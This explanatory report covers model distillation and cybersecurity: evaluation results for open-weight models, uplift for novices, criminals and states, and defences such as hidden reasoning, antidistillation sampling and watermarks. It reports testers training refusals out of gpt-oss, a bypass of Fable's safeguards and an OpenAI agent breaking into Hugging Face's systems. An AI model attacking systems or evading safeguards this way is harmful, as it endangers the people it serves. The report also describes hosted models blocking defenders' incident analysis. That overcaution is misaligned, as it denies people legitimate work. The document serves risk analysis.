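AISI summarises these results as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This understates how far V4-Pro lagged on the simulated network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of security skill even at release. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The larger gap on the longer task fits the earlier evidence that distilled and smaller models fall furthest behind on tasks with many steps. However, AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked security skill or because they couldn't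 sustain work on a long task.

The open-weight models were also cheaper, by very different amounts:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per narrow task, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Cost per narrow task, Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| One full network run, Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| One full network run, Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |

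The per-task costs include only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. All the figures are based on developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

The saving from GLM-5.2 is unremarkable. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated from other kinds of test, they would fall 2.4-fold in four months anyway. V4-Pro's cost advantage is much bigger than that. A person with $85 could run it through the whole simulated attack about 70 times, which partly makes up for its lower skill if only one attempt has to succeed.

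AISI lists several limits. It didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer networks than tasks. The results apply only to computer security. The older figure of six to ten months also comes from internal tests, which outsiders can't check.

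A more important limit is that the method only measures how long ago a closed model had the skill that an open one has now. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in security skill that AISI had recorded, and neither open-weight model had caught up with them. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether later open models will repeat those jumps. The measured gap can therefore look small until open models fail to match a jump, which only later tests can show.

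The shrinking gap doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because better training methods or more chips would also shrink it. A company that relied entirely on copying could never take the lead, since it would have to wait for each teacher model to be released, but a company that did its own research with less money might trail by the same few months.

### Why is Kimi K3 weak at exploits?

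Kimi K3 was the next model that might have caught up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the results in July 2026 as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 was close to the best models on general tests. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much further behind in computer security.

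| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for milestones, from crashing the program to reading and writing its memory at will. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 earned its 32% from earlier milestones. It reached the last one in none of its 41 attempts, so its true success rate at that step on flaws like these is probably below about 7%.

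K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten runs, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

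The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains K3's uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so if Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have contained plenty of programming but few exploits, and K3 would have learned less about attacks than about programming. As support, The Decoder points out that the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards and found skills that ordinary customers can hardly reach and a distiller could hardly have copied.

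The mechanism is sound, and Anthropic made Fable's classifiers unusually strict. They block many requests that are probably harmless, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers some of these instead. A distiller who asked Fable for an exploit would probably have received a refusal or a worse answer from Opus 4.8.

Still, the classifiers probably don't explain much. Most of K3's alleged teachers were older than Fable, and models like Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably had little skill at exploits this difficult for K3 to copy, with or without a classifier. There is also no sign that Moonshot asked for exploits, so the classifiers may have had nothing to block. The agencies say it mainly took skills in software engineering and mathematics, and Anthropic's February list doesn't mention security.

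Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment suggests that blocking exploits is also an incomplete barrier. Kimi models could already write some exploit code before K3. When Anthropic investigated a report that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, it found that the older Kimi K2.7 and every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. K3's weakness is therefore in hard exploits, which are difficult for every model behind the frontier.

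The testers switched off the American safeguards, which showed that the leading models have the skill but not why K3 lacks it. The cause could be classifiers, Moonshot's choices or K3 being a less capable model. Testing without safeguards also makes the gap look wider than it would to a customer. With its classifiers on, a public American model might be less useful to an attacker than K3, despite being far more skilled.

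A simpler possible explanation is that Moonshot preferred to spend its effort on the coding and agent skills that customers pay for. Companies make their models better at exploits by building practice problems in which the model attacks real software and earns a reward for succeeding, and this takes expert work. GLM-5.2 also failed to complete a single exploit, though the agencies name different teacher models for it. Its developer may have had little interest in exploits either, but The Decoder's explanation still fits, because OpenAI restricts requests for exploits too.

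The speed of recent progress may explain even more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had raised the frontier sharply only that spring. Even without classifiers, a model half a year behind the frontier could be close on a general index, where scores rise slowly, but very far behind on a skill that the leaders had only just acquired.

The test conditions may also explain part of the gap. The institutes call their results preliminary and ran only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Testers with more time or with the weights might have gotten better results from K3. The limit of 100 million tokens could have lowered its score on the simulated network, since thezvi notes that K3 typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol on similar tests. Better tools or a higher limit would probably raise K3's scores somewhat, but going from no full exploits to 20 would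 take an unusually large improvement.

A fairer test of The Decoder's idea would compare K3 with the leading models on other skills that are as new and difficult as writing exploits but that Claude's classifiers don't restrict. If K3 were close behind on those and far behind only on exploits, the classifiers would be a likely explanation. The exploits that Saebo and colleagues got from a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released two months after K3, suggest that open-weight developers can get past the obstacle, whatever it is. Their tasks differ from ExploitBench's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the results show that a heavily distilled model can learn to write exploits.

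## Who gains the means to do harm?

Skilled criminals and organised groups probably gain the most from distilled models, because they can tell good output from bad and have a strong reason to avoid providers that monitor their use. Novices gain less because a model can't supply practical skill or judgement, and rich states gain less because they already have better options. Almost all of these users would download a model someone else had distilled. But so far, the misuse that Google has described in detail mostly involved hosted commercial models, and distillation had no clear part in it.

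What a distilled model adds for a particular person depends on what else that person could use. As a rough formula,

$$U = P_{\text{distilled}} - \max\big(P_{\text{hosted}},\; P_{\text{open}},\; P_{\text{tools}}\big)$$

where *U* is the uplift and each *P* is the chance of success with a distilled model, a hosted model, an existing open-weight model or ordinary tools. Suppose a fraudster would succeed 10% of the time with ordinary tools, 20% with a hosted model that often refuses and 30% with last year's open-weight model. A new distilled model that raises the chance to 35% adds 5 percentage points, not 25.

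People also differ in what they lack. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can substitute for some of the skill and knowledge and save money and time, but it can't provide a laboratory or trustworthy partners.

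### One graphics card or eight data-centre chips

People can now run models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, at home. It needs 17 to 19 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per number, according to Unsloth's guide, *Qwen3.8-27B*. That fits on a top gaming card, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X data-centre chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory.

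| | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 27 billion | About 104 billion |
| Memory at roughly 4 bits per number | 17 to 19 GB | 1,560 GB for the weights alone |
| Hardware | One gaming card | Eight data-centre chips |
| Cost | Under $2,500 to buy the card | About $38 an hour to rent the chips |

The rental price of $27,800 a month comes from *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), an article for the cloud company DigitalOcean. A heavy user who paid a host for each token would spend at most about $750 a month. Renting the chips therefore makes sense only for someone who keeps dozens of agents busy or will pay about 40 times more for privacy. A short job is much more affordable, at about $910 a day. But the cloud company still has the customer's payment details and can end the rental.

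Eight chips are not a strict minimum. A user's post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes running K3 mostly from the ordinary memory of an old server, which would be cheaper but presumably slow. Unsloth has compressed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model from 4.9 terabytes to 397 gigabytes by storing each of its numbers in about one bit, though such coarse rounding is likely to make the model somewhat less capable.

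The home model gives up less than its size suggests. Alibaba's Qwen team published scores for the 27-billion-parameter model and its 2.4-trillion-parameter sibling, Qwen3.8-Max, on the same four tests of programming agents:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B (previous version) | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
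| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3 | 42.2 | 56.6 | 70.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 36.2 | 42.3 | 55.9 | – |

On the four tests, the small model reaches between 75% and 91% of the large one's score. Alibaba doesn't say whether it distilled this model, though it did distil the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025. None of the tests measures security skill, and Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

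Anyone who can afford a gaming computer, including a novice or a criminal working alone, can therefore run a model like Qwen3.8-27B. Running K3 privately for months is practical for an organised group or a state. But people willing to use a hosting company can use K3 for $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The UK and American institutes found that K3's own refusals did not stop it from attempting attacks.

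### Making a model or downloading one

Hobbyists already distil models of this size and give them away. Jackrong released *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled*, a Qwen model trained on Claude's reasoning, with the training code and a guide for beginners. A quantised version of a later model in the same family, *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, solved 67.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model's makers warn that it has not had a full safety evaluation. A related model, *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2*, worked through 202 of the SWE-bench Verified problems on one gaming graphics card in 19.5 hours, about six minutes each.

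The distillation itself may have added little. On 350 general questions, Qwopus3.6-27B-v2 scored 87.4% and the ordinary Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.9%, a difference of nine questions that could easily be chance. But Alibaba's next free release tripled the score on DeepSWE. This comparison is loose because the tests are different, but it fits the earlier finding that someone who distills a model themselves mostly gains a head start over someone who waits for the next free release.

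Making a model is worthwhile when no free model has the skill someone wants, such as attacking an obscure kind of industrial equipment. The maker then needs suitable examples and people who can check them. VulnLLM-R required both. Few criminals have either, and novices lack the expertise to do the work.

### The novice

A novice can already get help from a hosted model with anything that looks innocent. A downloaded model will also help with requests that a host would block, but earlier free models already did that. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points to several "uncensored" models online, including versions of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Another such model gives a novice little extra help unless it is noticeably more skilled.

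A more capable small model helps a novice most with work that needs no checking, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. It helps less with finding software flaws, because a novice would struggle to pick out the real ones among the model's many false alarms.

The best evidence on novices comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked in a real laboratory without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks were modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

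Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 recorded steps.

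The trial doesn't settle what later models can do, partly because it was unlikely to detect a fairly large effect of the 2025 ones. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, but so few did that a doubling of the odds of success would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time.

The models have also improved since. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks. Earlier models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer such errors. The participants weren't skilled users either. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because it shows how to do the work by hand.

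*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect when the work took place entirely on a computer, with models raising novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two studies suggest that models help a lot with the text-based parts of biology and much less with laboratory work. A better model could help more in the laboratory by diagnosing failed experiments, but a real attacker would also face obstacles that Hong and colleagues removed by supplying the laboratory and its materials and simplifying some of the procedures.

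Nobody in the trial used a distilled copy of a leading model. A student distilled from one of those models in 2025 would probably have helped no more than its teacher did, but a student distilled from a teacher released in late 2026 could help more.

### The skilled criminal

A skilled criminal can test the code a model writes, discard its false alarms and finish what it leaves half done. A local model appeals to this person because nobody can close the account, read the logs or block a request. A small distilled model also costs little to run, even when a task is repeated thousands of times.

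Even so, criminals seem willing to go to considerable trouble for hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes one such program that uses Gemini to write part of its code. It also describes Xanthorox, a toolkit for criminals whose sellers advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*). Google found that the toolkit actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

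By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found attackers using automated systems to obtain anonymous, premium access to commercial models. People who pay for that access presumably think the extra capability is worth the risk of a ban. In another case, Android malware sent descriptions of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returned instructions on where to tap. Developers often distil small, cheap models of this kind from larger ones, but the attackers used Flash-Lite through Google's service, so Google could disable their accounts.

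The model used in the most serious criminal case in the May edition is unknown. Criminals planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google is highly confident that AI helped them find and exploit the flaw, because the code had features typical of a language model's writing, including an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The criminals may have used another company's hosted model or an open-weight model, distilled or not.

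Google did see many attempts at unauthorised distillation in 2025, including one campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. They came from companies and researchers, and none came from the state-backed groups that Google tracks. Google warns that an attacker could copy a coding model to use it without safeguards, but describes no case of this. (Some attackers did use what Google calls a "distilled" knowledge base of 85,000 old vulnerability reports. That is text for a model to read as it works, and involves no student.)

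These reports can't show that criminals rarely use local models. Google can see what people ask Gemini, but it can't see how they use a model on their own computers unless the output turns up in an attack. Even then, as the authentication case shows, Google may not be able to tell from the code which model wrote it.

### The organised group

An organised group can afford to rent hardware for K3 and hire people who know how to train models. OpenAI studied roughly this kind of adversary in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed a group with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then acted as that group, using OpenAI's own methods to further train the 120-billion-parameter version.

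First they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and a mix of public, expert-written and synthetic data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though usually by a small margin, and OpenAI had not given the rival open models the same training. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model scored below o3 and failed all five simulated networks unless it had hints. Most failures came from general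 weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too soon.

In a small test of distillation, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful attempts at the puzzles by an early version of o3, but its score did not improve. SERA, by contrast, improved greatly when it was trained on a stronger model's coding trajectories. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily to work as an agent, so it had little left to learn from the examples. If so, distillation adds most to models that have had little such training, and a group that starts from a well-trained free model would gain less from it.

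OpenAI had an interest in finding its own release safe, but it published the method and many of the limits. The team's data were narrow and its tools simple, so a determined group might have done better. More seriously, the comparison with o3 is now out of date. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and the best models were improving by about 14 points a year. If that pace held, the best models would be about 23 points above o3 by December 2026.

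Open-weight models have also passed o3. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the closed frontier by about 8 points, the same margin by which GPT-5.5 led GPT-5. That put them at about the level of GPT-5, which Epoch AI scored about 7 points above o3. An organised group can now download a better model than o3, which OpenAI used as its yardstick, without spending millions on training.

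The index doesn't measure dangerous skills directly, but security tests also suggest an improvement. K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs, while the altered gpt-oss couldn't complete even an easy network without hints. The networks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious danger.

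### The state

A rich state can buy chips, hire experts and train or steal models, so a distilled model mostly saves it money. State-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have still used Gemini for research, phishing and programming. Google saw APT45, a group linked to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. A local model would suit this work well, because each prompt is simple and sending so many makes a hosted account easy to notice.

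Poorer states could gain more, especially if sanctions or export controls block their access to American services and chips. As Zhang recounts, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow security tasks. Those tasks don't cover weapons, but the result makes it plausible that such a state could soon download comparable help, if it can't already. A government could easily find eight chips to run a model like K3. Distillation matters here mainly to the extent that it helped these models' developers reach that level sooner.

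### Open models in defenders' hands

Defenders also use these downloadable models. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events. The models' hosts blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers.

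The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. They recommend that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need it.

Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that it was OpenAI's. Because the model came from a closed developer, the episode is not evidence about criminals using open weights. An open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped with the clean-up. If the American agencies are right that Z.ai trained its models on the outputs of American ones, the clean-up may have benefited from unauthorised distillation.

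Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His view is unsurprising, since his company's business depends on open models, but the practical problem was real. Commercial hosts could reduce it by exempting verified defenders from some safeguards. The victim of a break-in would still have to send its secrets to another company, and to get verified during the emergency if it hadn't already.

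### Does cheap access favour attack or defence?

In cybersecurity, the usual argument for attack is that an intruder needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, and the attacker independently finds each one with probability *a*. The chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw to use is

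$$1 - \big(1 - a(1-d)\big)^n$$

With 20 flaws and equally good tools (*a* = *d* = 0.5), the attacker has a 99.7% chance of success. If the defender's tools improve until they catch 90% of the flaws, that chance falls only to 64%.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the two sides find flaws independently. If both run the same free model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who runs it first leaves the attacker much less to find. Defenders of widely used software have an advantage because they can scan their code before they publish it, and one repair can protect every user. Fort's scan of FreeBSD's core was cheap enough to show that even a small volunteer project could afford to do this.

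The repair only works once people install it, though, and many organisations take months or use equipment that no longer receives updates. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and cheap models should help them build an attack from it more quickly. Zhang cites a poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. That seems right for hospitals, town councils and others that update slowly. With well-maintained software, defenders may gain the advantage once developers have fixed the backlog of old flaws.

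Attackers gain less from a cheap but unreliable model when they need to stay hidden. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many attempts in private on a copy of the software, but on a company's live network, hundreds of failures would probably set off alarms.

If a model helps at all in biology, defenders are worse placed there than in software. A vaccine or drug takes far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software fix. Most people who do this work belong to known institutions, which can apply for supervised access to the best hosted models, so they have less need of open weights. Attackers are the ones who benefit from a model that requires no account and keeps no log. Cheap, unsupervised access therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders in biology, although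 the difficulty of laboratory work still limits how many people could use it.

Distilling coding and tool use adds to this danger only indirectly. As models are made smaller, they lose factual knowledge faster than programming skill, as Mistral's pruned models did, and biology depends heavily on facts. A small model that can search the web may recover some of those facts. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse, and a person with a good downloaded agent could do both at little cost.

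## Can a developer stop others from distilling its model?

A developer can make unauthorised distillation slower, more expensive and easier to prove, but no defence so far stops it while leaving the model fully useful to paying customers. Hiding the model's full reasoning helps, though a student model can still learn much from what is still visible. Altering the answers to make them poor training data has worked in small experiments, but it makes the answers worse for honest users, and later tests have found it fragile. None of these measures protects a model whose weights are already public.

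### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are such useful training material that OpenAI and Anthropic give most customers only a summary of them. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many companies have also stopped returning token probabilities, so outsiders get only text.

In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The share of the gain that summaries remove depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 60%, summaries would have cut its gain from 20.4 points to 11.8, leaving more than half.

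Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic gives the customer's software a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can use to look up the reasoning later. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had nonetheless recovered some of the hidden reasoning. Anthropic has since limited what new accounts can do with these references, which has forced some developers to update their software.

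Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives honest customers of a record they may need. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) reports opening the logs of a coding session to read Claude's reasoning and finding only a 600-character code. A company that has promised an auditor a record of why its agent acted can't produce one from such logs. Anthropic does provide the full reasoning under an enterprise agreement, so the problem mostly affects small customers.

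### Finding distillers among the customers

Companies can also check who their customers are. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks make each fraudulent account harder to open, but Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 of them at once, so a company also has to monitor account activity after sign-up.

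A single request reveals little about whether the sender is distilling the model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many businesses might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than expected for their price.

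Anthropic now runs classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, and 许 reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, a million of them from distillers, and its classifier catches 90% of those million. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests, it blocks 99,000 of them a day, about a tenth of everything it blocks. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so some customers pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

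Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the company's combined safeguards cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. The figure counts reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). But Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the measured amount could also fall if distillers became better at hiding or moved to another company's model.

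The remaining exchanges may still be enough to train a student. If Alibaba's alleged rate of about 1.6 million exchanges a day fell by the same 90 to 99%, between 16,000 and 160,000 a day would remain. At 50 exchanges per task, a distiller would need about three weeks to seven months to collect 72,000 trajectories, the number Ai2 collected for SERA. That delay would matter to a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but much less to someone who wants one specialised model.

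Distillers can also spread their requests across several companies, cloud platforms and resellers, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the three agencies want companies to compare activity routinely. The White House plans to share what it knows with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. There is some evidence that sharing information helps, since other companies' observations supported some of Anthropic's attributions in February. However, if one company wrongly identifies an honest customer as a distiller, several others could close that customer's accounts too.

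### Antidistillation sampling

The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that a company "subtly alter responses" when it suspects distillation, so that the stolen answers are less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method. A model can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways, and the method makes the teacher favour the words that would most harm a student trained on them.

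The developer doesn't know which student its text will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's error on a set of problems, such as mathematics questions, and works out which direction of change in its weights would raise that error fastest. It then makes a copy of the proxy and moves the copy's weights a tiny step, ε, in that direction, which makes the copy slightly worse at those problems.

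Whenever the teacher is about to write a word, both copies give their probabilities for every candidate *w*. The developer compares them:

$$\Delta(w) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(w) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(w)}{\varepsilon}$$

If Δ is positive, the worse copy finds the word more likely than the original does. Training the proxy on that word would therefore tend to push it towards the worse copy. The teacher picks its next word with probability

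$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(w)\right)$$

where *T* is the usual temperature. The first term keeps the text close to what the teacher would have written anyway, and λ sets how strongly the second term spoils it for training.

Suppose the teacher has just written "Betty has $50," and is choosing between three words at *T* = 1. The values here are invented:

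| Next word | Δ | Normal probability (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| then | +1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| fibre | +3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

At the mild setting, the teacher mostly swaps one sensible word for another, but at the strong setting it writes nonsense more than half the time. Savani and colleagues' sample traces deteriorate similarly. At a mild setting, the teacher solved a problem about savings in mostly ordinary English. At a stronger one, it began with stray words, including "fiber" and "drinks", but then solved a problem about paintings correctly. At the strongest setting shown, long stretches were gibberish.

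The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the student. Because the proxy and the student came from different families, the result shows that the developer doesn't need to guess the student's design. With models of these sizes, the two proxy copies nearly double the computation required, though the same proxy would add little to the computation for a very large teacher.

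Savani and colleagues compared their method, antidistillation sampling, with raising the temperature, which also makes text less useful for training by making it more random. To push the student below its score before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher could lower the student's score as much and still answer 70% of the questions correctly. Within the milder range of settings, Libon and colleagues reported roughly a 40% loss for the student alongside a 20% loss for the teacher.

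That is much better than adding randomness, but it still harms customers, because the teacher's error rate on school-level arithmetic rises from 18% at the mild setting to 30%. No company could impose that on everyone, so it would have to give altered answers only to customers it suspects, which makes the method only as fair as the detection behind it. Unlike a programmer who is wrongly banned, one who is wrongly given altered answers may not know it and may put faulty code into use.

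The method has done poorly in later tests. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, found that small, realistic changes in the assumptions about the distiller could reverse the conclusion about whether the method worked. Even a distiller with no more access than Savani and colleagues had assumed could train a noticeably better student than the original results suggested. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such defences fail when the student is trained further with reinforcement learning, which developers of reasoning models commonly do.

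Other researchers have tried to improve on it. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) notes that the stronger methods tend to make the teacher less accurate and its reasoning less natural, and proposes editing the reasoning only after the teacher has found its answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) finds that altered traces from earlier methods are easy to spot, and proposes changing a few important sentences instead. This matters because the three agencies report that Chinese companies already check answers for countermeasures.

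Companies have begun to use simpler alterations. Libon and colleagues recount that leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic silently adds made-up tool descriptions to some sessions. They warn that an overrated defence may be worse than none if companies or regulators rely on it and neglect better ones. Following the agencies' recommendation seems a reasonable way to annoy distillers and waste their money, but the published tests don't justify treating it as reliable protection.

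### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half afresh at every step, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured half. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If *k* of *n* words are favoured, the distance from chance is

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

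In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 would be favoured words. Finding 140 gives *z* = 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. A student trained on enough marked text may also learn to favour the same words, so the teacher's owner can prompt a suspected copy and count them in its answers. The owner can also check for a fingerprint, which is a distinctive response such as an odd answer to a question that only the owner would think to ask.

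*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a model to reword reasoning traces so that they carry a watermark. The researchers could then detect the watermark in student models by asking only a few questions, with almost no false alarms. In principle, this harms honest users much less than antidistillation sampling does, because the rewording doesn't have to make the text worse.

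An owner can test for the watermark only after the student model exists, and if the student's weights are public, nobody can recall them. A positive result also shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text, not who collected the text or whether the student's developer knew where it came from. A company that gathers training data from the web could pick up another model's watermark by accident.

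Watermarks could still help settle disputes over distillation. If Claude Fable 5's answers had carried a strong watermark, an independent body could have checked the accusation against Moonshot by testing Kimi K3's downloadable weights, provided Anthropic let it use the watermark's key.

### What the developer can't control

Some distillers send ordinary questions. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and kept at least some of the answers. Those customers thought they were using Kimi and wanted help with their work, so a filter that looks for unnatural questions would not have flagged their requests.

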